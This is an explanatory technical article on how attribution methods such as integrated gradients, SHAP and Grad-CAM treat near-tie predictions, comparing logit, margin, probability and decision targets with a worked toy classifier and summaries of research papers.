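# How feature attribution methods behave near a classifier's decision boundary

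## What are logits, margins, decision boundaries and attributions?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They take a trained model and one input, and give each feature of that input (a pixel, a word, a column of a loan application) a score for its part in the output. Engineers use these scores to debug models, and experts may consult them before trusting a prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applies its method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and suggests that specialists could use the results when deciding borderline grades.

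In a borderline case the model has almost given a different answer, and it is less obvious what an attribution means there. A very small classifier is enough to show the difficulty. It has three features and two classes, A and B, and it computes one score per class:

z_A = 3x1 + x2 + 2x3

z_B = x1 + 2.9x2 + 2x3

It then picks the class with the higher score. At the input x = (1, 1, 1) the scores are 6.0 and 5.9, so it picks A by 0.1. An explanation of this prediction might list what raised A's score or what put A ahead of B, and these lists differ even for a model this simple.

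### Logits, softmax and the margin

The scores z_A and z_B are logits: the numbers a classifier gives its classes before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For two classes that gives

p_A = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_A − z_B)))

Here e^6.0 is about 403 and e^5.9 is about 365, so p_A is 403/768, or 0.525. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the logits, as the right-hand form shows, so logits of 106.0 and 105.9 would also give 0.525.

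That difference, the winning class's logit minus the runner-up's, is the margin. In the example the margin is 0.1. As a function of the input it is 2x1 − 1.9x2, because the term 2x3 appears in both logits and cancels. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two classes have equal logits, which makes the margin zero. In the example it is the plane 2x1 = 1.9x2, where x3 can take any value.

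A prediction is a near tie when its margin is small compared with the feature contributions that add up to it. For example, if one feature adds 2 to the margin and another subtracts 1.9, the margin is 0.1 and the prediction is a near tie. Contributions of 0.06 and 0.04 would also give a margin of 0.1, but the prediction would not be a near tie by this definition.

### A small margin is not a small distance

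The margin is in units of logits and the distance to the boundary is in units of the input, so a small margin doesn't always mean that the input is close to the boundary. For a linear model, the exact distance is the margin divided by the length of its gradient, which lists the rate at which the margin changes as each feature changes. In the example, the gradient is (2, −1.9, 0) and its length is √(2² + 1.9²) = 2.76, so the distance is 0.1/2.76 = 0.036. The nearest tied input is roughly (0.974, 1.025, 1), which is reached by moving along the boundary normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) explains that for a linear classifier with a single output score, the gradient points along this normal at every input.

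Multiplying every coefficient in the model by ten raises the margin to 1.0 and p_A to 0.731, so the prediction looks more confident. But the boundary does not move, and the distance to it is still 0.036.

Some papers also call the distance a margin. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) warn in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that the two quantities are "very different" despite their similar names. For a deep network, they approximate the distance with the same kind of ratio, dividing the difference between two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients at the input. The ratio is only a first-order estimate because the gradients change on the way to the boundary, but computing the exact distance is intractable. The distance also depends on how one measures a step. If every feature may move by up to the same amount, the divisor becomes the sum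 of the absolute gradients, and the example's distance is 0.1/3.9 = 0.026.

With more than two classes, the runner-up's boundary may not be the nearest one. Suppose a third class's logit is 0.5 below A's, and the difference between their gradients has length 20. Its boundary with A is then 0.5 / 20 = 0.025 away, closer than B's.

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested how well the margin can stand in for the distance to the boundary in real networks. They used image classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny input changes chosen to flip the prediction, and estimated each test image's distance by searching for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. Margin and distance correlated strongly in most of the models (up to 0.86) but more weakly in two. This is decent evidence about robustly trained models but little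 evidence about ordinary ones. They also point out that when a model has no robustness at all, every input lies close to the boundary, whatever its margin.

### The attribution methods

Every attribution has a target, the single number that the method attributes to the features. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit of one class, while *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allows either a logit or a probability. Below, f is the target the user has chosen. Most methods also need a baseline, b, which is a reference input that represents absent features. Common choices are a black image, the average of the data, or all zeros.

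| Method | Score for feature i | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | ∂f/∂xi at x | One backward pass through the model |
| Gradient times input | xi · ∂f/∂xi at x | The same pass, then multiply by the feature's value |
| Integrated gradients | (xi − bi) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi at b + α(x − b) dα | Average the gradient over points on the straight line from b to x |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with xi set to bi) | One extra run of the model per feature |
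| LIME | φi in the linear formula φ0 + Σ φj·zj that best fits f on masked copies of x | Mask random sets of features, run the model on each copy, fit a weighted regression |
| SHAP | Average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all orderings of the features, where S holds the features that come before i | Sample sets of features, and fill the gaps from background data |

The input gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in a feature, whereas the other attributions measure how much the feature contributed to the output compared with a baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of two investments, in which the final capital is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar would earn more in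 the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. Ranking the investments by contribution therefore reverses the gradient's order, and both rankings are correct.

Gradient times input attempts the second job using only the slope at x, so it fails if the model's output has flattened out there. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger values. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it accounts for the whole output. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the path from 0 to 2, which gives one half, and multiplies it by the distance of 2, so the feature gets a score of 1. In practice the integral is approximated by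 a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

Occlusion does not use gradients. It replaces one feature with its baseline value, leaves the others unchanged and records the change in output (*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, 2023).

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes many features at once. Each masked copy of the input has a list of switches z, where zj is 1 if feature j keeps its value and 0 if it does not. LIME fits a linear formula in those switches to the model's outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The fitted coefficients are the attribution.

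SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) scores features using a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players in a cooperative game. The features are the players, and v(S) is the target's value when only the features in S are present. A feature's score is the average change in v when that feature is added, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added one at a time. The usual way to evaluate v(S) is to keep the input's own values for the features in S, fill in the others from rows of a background dataset, and average the outputs. The number of possible sets doubles with every feature, so exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, according to Sarpong and Commey. KernelSHAP, a popular estimator, therefore fits the same kind of regression as LIME to a sample of masks, but with weights that would give the exact Shapley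 values if every possible mask were used.

### Completeness, and the example worked through

An attribution satisfies completeness if its scores sum to the target at the input minus the target at the baseline. For integrated gradients, this follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change between its ends. Exact Shapley values also satisfy completeness, but occlusion generally does not. For example, for the function x1·x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 1. These scores sum to 2, but the output differs by only 1 between the input and the baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature one half.

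Completeness does not determine how the total is divided among the features. For the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley value splits it evenly between x1 and x2. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other, which seems reasonable. The total also depends on the baseline, which is awkward when the total is as small as 0.1.

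For the running example, take a zero baseline and let logit A be the target. The gradient of z_A is (3, 1, 2) at every point on the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), so its average is (3, 1, 2) too. Each feature travels a distance of 1, and the attribution is

(3, 1, 2), which sums to 6.0.

With the margin as the target the gradient is (2, −1.9, 0) all the way along, and the attribution is

(2, −1.9, 0), which sums to 0.1.

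We can also get the second list by subtracting logit B's attribution, (1, 2.9, 2), from logit A's, which gives (2, −1.9, 0). This works because integrated gradients is linear in the target, so subtracting the two logits' attributions gives the attribution of their difference.

The choice of method would have made little difference here. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion give the same attributions on a linear model with a zero baseline. SHAP gives them too, because x1 adds 3 to logit A no matter which features were added before it, and so does LIME if its regression has no penalty that shrinks the coefficients. The plain input gradient also matches, but only because each feature equals 1. Whatever seems odd about explaining this near tie must therefore come from the arithmetic of near ties or from the choice of target and baseline, not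 from the choice of method or curvature in the model.

On real networks, attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Unstable, unfaithful, uninformative

Critics often call attributions unreliable, which can mean at least three things. An attribution may be unstable, meaning it changes when nothing important has changed. It may be unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes the model. Or it may be uninformative, meaning it is accurate but doesn't help the reader. A method can have any one of these faults without the other two, and each needs a different remedy.

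Instability is clearest when only the random seed changes. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that refuses a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features, while a second run on the same model and applicant ranks savings, checking account status and credit history as the top three. The rankings differ because the estimator uses random sampling.

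Attributions can also be unstable when the input changes slightly. Max-sensitivity, a standard measure of this, is the largest change in the attribution as the input moves within a given radius. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) collects earlier findings of this instability, and others in which preprocessing or a method's settings changed the attribution.

Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches the model's behaviour. One common test is infidelity, the average squared error when the attribution is used to predict how the target changes under many perturbations of the input. For logit A, the list (3, 1, 2) has an infidelity of zero, whatever the perturbations. The list (2, 2, 2) is less faithful, although it also sums to 6.0 and so satisfies completeness, and a method that always returned it would be perfectly stable. Setting x1 to zero lowers logit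 A by 3, not the 2 that this list gives, and if each perturbation removes a single feature at random, the list's infidelity is 0.67.

Something similar happens with real methods. Sarpong and Commey describe tests of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method for image models. In these tests, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, and the method produced much the same attribution map.

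A claim that an explanation is unfaithful needs to name the test used. Sufficiency measures how much the model's score changes if one keeps only the top-ranked features, and comprehensiveness measures how far it drops if one removes them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that these two tests and a third, infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

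Stability and faithfulness can also conflict. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) studies rankings of collinear features, which carry nearly the same information. A ranking from a single model orders every feature, but the order is unstable from one evaluation to the next. Averaging over many models makes the ranking more stable but leaves the collinear features tied.

Whether an attribution is informative depends on the reader and what they want to know, so tests on the model alone can't settle it. For example, the list (3, 1, 2) is stable and perfectly faithful to logit A, but it contains nothing about B, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know how B came within 0.1 of winning. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows earlier work in distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, the degree to which people find an explanation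 reasonable. How reasonable an attribution looks doesn't show whether it is right about the model, even when it highlights exactly what a human expert would.

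## Does an attribution explain the winning class or its lead over the runner-up?

When the target is the winning class's logit, the running example's attribution is (3, 1, 2), so x3 contributes 2 of logit A's 6 points and ranks second. But x3 adds nothing to the margin, and A would lead by 0.1 whatever value x3 took. As an explanation of A's win, the attribution therefore gives too much weight to x3, which made no difference, and makes x2 look like mild support for A when x2 cut A's lead by 1.9.

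### Adding the same amount to every logit

Suppose someone builds a second version of the classifier by adding 5x3 to both logits:

z_A = 3x1 + x2 + 7x3

z_B = x1 + 2.9x2 + 7x3

At (1, 1, 1) the logits are now 11.0 and 10.9. The margin is still 0.1 and p_A is still 0.525. The two versions also agree on every other input, because the extra term cancels when softmax compares the logits. With integrated gradients and a zero baseline, the attributions are:

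| Target | Original model | With 5x3 added to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Logit A | (3, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 7) |
| Logit B | (1, 2.9, 2) | (1, 2.9, 7) |
| Margin | (2, −1.9, 0) | (2, −1.9, 0) |
| Probability of A | (0.50, −0.47, 0) | (0.50, −0.47, 0) |

For logit A, x3 has become the top feature, with more than twice the score of x1. Subtracting 4x3 from both original logits would instead give x3 a score of −2, as if it counted against A. These versions of the model all produce identical probabilities and decisions.

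Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) argue in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Adding any function of the input, g(x), to every logit multiplies softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor, e^g(x), so the probabilities and the training loss do not change. However, the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values have the same problem. They are all linear in the output being explained, so adding g to a logit adds g's attribution to that logit's attribution.

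"Meaningless" seems slightly too strong to me. The list (3, 1, 7) is faithful to logit A in the second model, but it does not separate the part of the logit that has no effect on the classifier's output from the rest.

The same trick works on VGG19, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) summed the activations at the top left position of the network's last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then ran Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap by adding up the feature maps of a late layer, weighted by the target's average gradient. On a photograph with a football, Grad-CAM applied to the logit highlighted the ball in the original network and the upper left corner in the altered one. Grad-CAM applied to the probability gave the same heatmap for both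 networks. This is a proof of concept on a few pictures, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities, and hence their gradients, unchanged on every picture.

Lerma and Lucas think it conceivable that a shared term like this could arise without sabotage, since it doesn't change the training loss and minimising that loss therefore doesn't remove it. However, many training recipes also penalise large weights, which discourages such a term. In a linear softmax classifier with a penalty on squared weights, among weights that give the same predictions, the penalty is smallest when each feature's weights sum to zero across the classes. The running example would then become z_A = x1 − 0.95x2 and z_B = −x1 + 0.95x2, with the same margin as before. Logit A's attribution would be (1, −0.95, 0), exactly half of the margin's. So whether a single logit's attribution is informative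 about the lead can depend on a training detail that has no effect on this model's predictions.

### The gradient of a probability

The probability is immune to shared terms because its gradient already contains the other classes. To derive it, start from the logarithm of the softmax formula:

log p_a = z_a − log Σ e^(z_k)

The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities. Multiplying through by p_a turns the gradient of log p_a into the gradient of p_a:

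∇p_a = p_a (∇z_a − Σ p_k ∇z_k)

The sum runs over all classes, including a. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the formula can also take a form in which every term compares a with one rival:

∇p_a = p_a Σ p_k (∇z_a − ∇z_k), summing over the rivals k

With two classes, the probability's gradient is p_a·p_b times the margin's gradient. At an exact tie both probabilities are one half, so the factor is a quarter. In the running example the factor is 0.525 × 0.475, or 0.249, and the probability's gradient is (0.499, −0.474, 0). It ranks the features in the same order as the margin's gradient, and its x3 component is zero.

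At a three-way tie each probability is one third and the gradient is

∇p_a = (2∇z_a − ∇z_b − ∇z_c) / 9

which compares class a with both rivals equally.

The factor p_a·p_b matters more far from the boundary. At a margin of 10, it is about 0.000045, roughly 5,500 times smaller than at a tie, so the gradient of the probability is almost zero even if the features still strongly affect the margin. This is a common reason to prefer logits, but it doesn't apply near a tie, where the factor is close to its maximum.

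At any input, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds, log(p_a/(1 − p_a)), point in the same direction and differ only in length. With two classes, the log-odds are the margin. SHAP and LIME can also explain either probabilities or log-odds, but they rely on larger changes to the input, so this equivalence does not hold for them.

### How far the target changes the ranking

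It does not carry over to integrated gradients either. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an attribution has no definite meaning until its user has specified five things: the score, what stays fixed, the output in question, the process that generates that output, and the features that may receive credit. The score is the target in the running example. Nguyen tested its effect by changing only the score.

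The language model OLMoE-1B-7B answered 120 questions from a public dataset, using up to 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. For the tokens it generated, Nguyen computed integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline with three targets: the token's logit, its log-probability and its probability. Nguyen compared how the prompt's tokens ranked under each target.

| Targets compared | Spearman rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
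|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising because a token's probability and its log-probability always rise and fall together. Their attributions can still differ because each adds up changes along the path from the baseline to the input. Suppose the token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 early on the path and from 0.5 to 0.9 later. The early rise adds 2.3 to the log-probability but only 0.009 to the probability, while the later rise adds 0.59 to the log-probability and 0.4 to the probability. Features that drive the early rise therefore get most of the credit when the target is the log-probability and almost none when it is the probability. This can't happen in the two-class running example, because the gradient keeps the same direction along the whole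 path.

I would not treat these correlations as exact, because some of the disagreement between targets may be numerical error. OLMoE routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the routing can change abruptly along the path. In a separate test on 60 of the questions, Nguyen found that the sum of the attributions was off from its correct value by a median of 47%, even with 200 integration steps. Nguyen also didn't select tokens that had nearly lost to another token or include the margin among the targets. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of target can substantially reorder a list, but not how large this effect is near a tie.

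### Comparing the winner with one rival

The most direct remedy is to ask why the model chose A rather than B. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) take this form of question from research on how people explain things to each other. If someone asks why a firm hired one applicant rather than another, a sensible answer leaves out that the applicant applied for the job, because although applying was a cause of the hiring, both candidates did it. In the running example, x3 plays the same role as applying for the job.

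Their method works on the last hidden layer of a text classifier. The network encodes the text as a vector h, and each class's logit is the product of h with that class's weight vector. The steps are:

1. Subtract the rival's weight vector from the winner's to get a direction, u = w_A − w_B. The product of u and h is the margin.
2. Project h onto u. This discards every component at right angles to u, and those components contribute equally to both logits.
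3. Remove a word or a concept from the input and repeat the projection.
4. Compare the winner's share, p_A/(p_A + p_B), before and after the removal. The drop is the contrastive effect of the word or concept.

If we treat the three features of the running example as the hidden layer, then u is (2, −1.9, 0) and the projection of (1, 1, 1) is (0.026, −0.025, 0). Its length is 0.036, the distance to the decision boundary given in the previous section. The logits of the projected vector are 0.054 and −0.046, which differ by 0.1, so the projection keeps the whole margin and removes nearly everything else. The method gives x3 a score of zero, which is correct because setting x3 to zero doesn't change A's share.

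Jacovi and colleagues applied this to a model that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Earlier work had found that such models tend to predict entailment when all the main words of the second sentence also occur in the first. Among examples where the model predicted entailment, removing information about this overlap lowered entailment's share by 0.433 against neutral, but by only 0.006 against contradiction. A non-contrastive explanation would show that overlap supports entailment. A contrastive one also shows that overlap hardly helps the model distinguish entailment from contradiction, which matters if those two classes nearly tied.

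The method removes a concept by deleting the directions in the hidden layer from which a linear model could detect it. A result near zero therefore shows only that the final layer did not use the concept. Earlier layers may have used it, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

Another option is to apply an ordinary attribution method to the margin. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, do this for an image classifier and list low-margin predictions among the method's intended uses. They break down the activations of the network's penultimate layer into ten recurring visual patterns per class, which they call concepts. They then compute integrated gradients of the margin with respect to the concepts, using the absence of all concepts as the baseline, and split each concept's score into its effects on the winner's logit and the rival's. In the running example,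 x3 adds 2 to the margin through logit A and takes 2 away through logit B.

Visser and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the beagle and the English foxhound, two similar breeds that the model often confuses. Several concepts strongly raised both logits, so their effects on the margin partly cancelled. One concept from the beagle set even raised the foxhound logit more than the beagle logit. More of the beagle's concepts added to its lead when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the model confuses with the beagle less often.

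To check the scores, they deleted the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the margin more than deleting random concepts did. For concepts that favoured the rival, it also moved the margin more than deleting the concepts with the highest ordinary importance. This is reasonable evidence that the ranking is right. They are more cautious about the size of the scores, because the ten concepts only approximately reproduce the network's activations. The test also covers easily confused classes rather than individual images on which two classes nearly tied.

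### Which rival, when several are close?

With three or more classes, somebody has to choose what the winner is being compared with. Add a third class to the running example, with the logit z_C = 3x1 + 2.8x2. At (1, 1, 1) the logits of A, B and C are 6.0, 5.9 and 5.8, and the probabilities are 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301. Gradient times input gives the following scores for A's lead:

| Rival | x1 | x2 | x3 |
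|---|---|---|---|
| B, the runner-up | 2 | −1.9 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1.8 | 2 |
| Average of B and C | 1 | −1.85 | 1 |
| B and C weighted by probability | 1.05 | −1.85 | 0.95 |

A's lead over B comes from x1 and not x3, while its lead over C comes from x3 and not x1. Neither combined row shows this, although both are correct answers to a less specific question.

The last row is the weighted contrast that Wang and Wang proposed in *"Why Not Other Classes?"* (2022). It subtracts the rivals' attributions from the winner's, weighting each rival by its share of the probability not assigned to the winner. The gradient of the winner's probability, p_a, is p_a(1 − p_a) times this contrast, so a user can compute the contrast, up to scale, by switching the target of a gradient method from the logit to the probability.

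Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the work in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. In one experiment with nine ImageNet classifiers, they nudged each image's pixels in the direction given by an explanation, by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nudges based on the weighted contrast, or on the contrast with the runner-up alone, raised the target class's probability and the model's accuracy. Nudges based on the plain logit, or on the contrast with the average rival, mainly raised the logit. Following a logit's gradient raises the logit, as expected, but in real networks it is a poor way to help the class win.

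A second experiment comes closer to near ties. Eriksson and colleagues used a classifier of 200 bird species and kept only images where the runner-up had a probability above 0.1. On these images, the winner's average share of the top two classes' probability was 0.712, and the runner-up's was 0.288. They then kept the regions that a heatmap marked as positive for one of the two classes, and blurred the others. With Grad-CAM the shares changed as follows:

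| Regions kept | Heatmap from the logit | Heatmap from the weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for the winner | Winner's share 0.747 | Winner's share 0.858 |
| Positive for the runner-up | Runner-up's share 0.461 | Runner-up's share 0.759 |

The contrastive heatmap highlighted regions that were enough to reverse the result on average, while the logit's heatmap did not. The logit's heatmaps for the two classes also differed mostly in intensity, whereas the contrastive ones were almost complementary. These are the most relevant numbers available, but most of the images were probably not near ties, because a threshold of 0.1 also admits images where the winner was well ahead.

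The reproduced heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, presumably because the original paper gave too little detail about how they were drawn. Eriksson and colleagues also had to correct an equation, and learned from the original authors that the nudges had been three times larger than reported.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) compare three choices of rival in *DiffGradCAM*, a version of Grad-CAM whose target is the winner's logit minus a summary of the other logits. The summary can be their mean, their maximum, or the logarithm of their average exponential, which is a smooth compromise between the two. The gradient of this logarithm is the probability-weighted average of the rivals' gradients, so the third choice gives the weighted contrast again.

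Piland and colleagues computed heatmaps for 5,000 ImageNet images on four networks. With the mean as the rival, the heatmaps barely differed from ordinary Grad-CAM, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the maximum as the rival, the difference was between 0.03 and 0.09. They count the close match in favour of the mean because it makes their method a drop-in replacement. For a near tie I would count it against the mean, because the runner-up is only one of 999 rivals and the mean contains almost no information about it. A penalty on large weights would produce the same match, because it pushes the average of all the logits towards a constant, and subtracting a constant does not affect the gradient.

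Subtracting the mean does protect against manipulation. Piland and colleagues retrained the networks to move their heatmaps to the edges of the image, then measured how much each kind of heatmap changed. On the ResNet network, ordinary Grad-CAM changed by 0.232, the version with the mean by 0.057 and the version with the maximum by 0.091. The mean version was the most resistant of the three on three networks, but slightly worse than ordinary Grad-CAM on the fourth, ConvNeXt. Subtracting the mean may help because the retraining mostly added a term shared by all the logits, which any of these subtractions would remove.

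They also defend the mean as less noisy than the maximum, but to argue this they model the rival logits as random draws from one distribution. When the top two classes nearly tie, the runner-up is the specific class the reader wants to know about, not a random draw.

The maximum has a different weakness, which is that its attributions can change abruptly when the two classes behind the winner have similar logits. In the three-class example, reducing x3 from 1 to 0.94 leaves A in first place but makes C the runner-up, with logits of 5.88 for A, 5.78 for B and 5.80 for C. The contrast with the runner-up changes from (2, −1.9, 0) to (0, −1.8, 1.88), so x1's attribution falls to zero and x3's rises by nearly as much. The weighted contrast changes little, with x1 going from 1.05 to 0.99 and x3 staying at 0.95.

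If the reader has named a rival class, that class is the right one to compare against, even if it came third. Otherwise, the safest choice is to show a separate, labelled list for each class that came close. The weighted contrast is a sensible summary when there is room for only one list, but like any average it can hide disagreement. For example, a feature that favours A over B by 2 and C over A by 2 would score about zero, even though it is important to both comparisons.

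### What a single logit is still good for

Contrastive attributions discard evidence that the classes share, which the reader sometimes needs. A classifier might give two grades of disease nearly equal scores on a photograph of a retina because the photograph shows clear signs of both, or because it is too blurred to show signs of either. The margin could be 0.1 and the attribution the same in both cases. A doctor would want to know which, and could probably tell by looking at the two logits separately.

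Softmax training does not determine the overall level of the logits. In the running example, adding 5x3 to both logits raised them from about 6 to about 11 without adding any real evidence for A or B. Two high logits therefore don't show strong evidence for both classes unless there is another reason to trust their level.

Srinivas and Fleuret interpret a logit as a measure of how typical the input is of the class, on a logarithmic scale with an unknown constant. On this view, a blurred retinal image would get low logits for both classes. They tested the idea by adding a training term that brought this measure closer to the real distribution of the data. The gradients became more informative as explanations, and they became less informative when training pushed the other way. However, on a dataset of 100 kinds of object, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2% with the term's default setting. They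 conjecture that ordinary training produces some of this alignment by accident, but this gives little assurance that any particular logit measures typicality well.

Oh and Noh (2025) fix the level of the class scores by training new ones. Their method, in *Beyond Softmax*, keeps the original classifier for predictions and adds a copy of its final layers, retrained to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class. Adding the same amount to every class's score would change those answers, so the training loss penalises it. They tested the heatmaps by multiplying each image by its heatmap and measuring how far the model's confidence fell, where a smaller fall is better. For Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 network trained on bird species, the average fall shrank from 46.4% to 19.1%. Results elsewhere were mixed. For an older heatmap method on a VGG-16 network trained on car models, the average fall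 grew from 31.5% to 43.6%. The heatmaps also may not explain the classifier's decision. The new scores might show that a retina has signs of both grades, but the decision still depends on the original softmax scores, and the two sets of scores need not agree about a near tie.

In a classifier with 1,000 classes, concepts that raise both the beagle and foxhound logits do not separate those two dogs, but they may well be why both rank above the other 998 classes. A contrast with the foxhound leaves out this shared evidence, while an attribution of the beagle logit or a contrast with the average rival includes it. With many classes, attributing the single logit is therefore a reasonable way to explain how the beagle became one of the leading classes.

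In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) make the best experimental case for logits. They trained image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model predict a chosen class whenever it appears. Since they knew where the pattern was, they could check whether an attribution highlighted it. Gradient methods and integrated gradients located more of the pattern when applied to the logit than to the probability. Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to be better at finding the pixels whose repair disabled the backdoor when applied to the probability. The differences between using logits and using probabilities shrank as the number of classes grew.

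This test is nearly the opposite of a near tie. Training made the backdoor work almost every time, with a low loss, so the model is highly confident when the pattern is present. At high confidence, the gradient of the probability becomes small, which gives the logit an advantage. The pattern also supports only one class, so there is little shared evidence that a logit attribution could wrongly highlight. Although these conditions favor the logit, Yang and colleagues found that the weighted contrast with rival classes performed about as well for integrated gradients and its variants.

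## Can an attribution explain the decision itself rather than a score?

Logits, margins and probabilities are all scores, but someone who applies for a loan usually learns only the decision. An attribution method can target the decision if we code it as 1 when the classifier predicts A and 0 when it predicts B. The decision is then a step function of the margin, jumping from 0 to 1 where the margin changes from negative to positive.

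Gradient methods fail on the decision itself because it is a step function, so its input gradient is (0, 0, 0) everywhere off the decision boundary and undefined on it. Averaging gradients along a path doesn't help. On the straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the running example's margin grows steadily from 0 to 0.1, so A is ahead at every point after the start. The decision's gradient is zero at all these points, and integrated gradients gives every feature a score of zero. But if the tie at the baseline counts as a win for B, the decision has changed from 0 to 1 and the scores should sum to 1. Completeness fails here because its proof assumes a function without jumps.

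Gradient methods have to explain a score instead of the decision, and papers don't always make this substitution obvious. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), for example, defines the explanation of a decision as the gradient of a class's probability.

### Shapley values for the decision

Shapley values need only the target's value for each set of features, so the target can be a step function, such as the classifier's decision. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used them this way to measure voters' power. A group of voters is worth 1 if it can pass a motion and 0 if it can't, and a voter's power is the share of orderings of the voters in which adding that voter turns a losing group into a winning one.

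*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) applies the same idea to classifiers. It replaces the model's output with 1 if the predicted class matches the original input's and with 0 otherwise. Earlier work had found classifiers for which exact SHAP scores give more weight to a feature with no influence on a prediction than to the most influential feature. The paper traces this problem to the usual choice of v(S), the average of the model's numerical output, and not to Shapley's rule for dividing it.

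In the running example, x3 never changes the winner and gets zero, so only four sets of features matter. With a zero baseline they give:

| Features present | Margin | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Tie |
| x1 | 2 | A |
| x2 | −1.9 | B |
| x1 and x2 | 0.1 | A |

The baseline is a tie, as it is for any linear model whose logits have no constant terms, so the calculation needs a rule for ties. If a tie counts as B, adding x1 changes the winner from B to A whether it comes before or after x2, and adding x2 never changes the winner. The attribution is then (1, 0, 0). If a tie counts as A, adding x1 first changes nothing and adding it second changes the winner from B to A, so its average contribution is 0.5. Adding x2 first changes the winner from A to B and adding it second changes nothing, so its average contribution is −0.5. The attribution is then (0.5, −0.5, 0).

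The tie-breaking rule therefore determines whether x2 is irrelevant or as important as x1, even though it hardly ever affects a real prediction. Scoring the tie as one half gives (0.75, −0.25, 0), a compromise that is just as arbitrary.

Now reduce x1 from 1 to 0.94, so that B wins by 0.02. The Shapley values for each target are:

| Target | x1 = 1, A wins by 0.1 | x1 = 0.94, B wins by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
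| Margin | (2, −1.9, 0) | (1.88, −1.9, 0) |
| Probability of A | (0.39, −0.36, 0) | (0.37, −0.37, 0) |
| Decision, tie counts as B | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| Decision, tie counts as A | (0.5, −0.5, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |

The margin's attribution changes in one entry, by 0.12, in proportion to the change in x1. The decision's attribution changes by 0.5 in each of two entries, entirely as x1 crosses 0.95, so moving x1 from 0.951 to 0.949 would change it just as much.

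When the winner changes, the scores of x1 and x2 jump by the same amount. Only the sets that contain both features change value, and Shapley's rule splits the loss of 1 equally between the two features. The gap between their scores is therefore 1 in every decision row of the table. The feature that favoured A more is the same on both sides of the boundary, but the ranking by absolute size changes.

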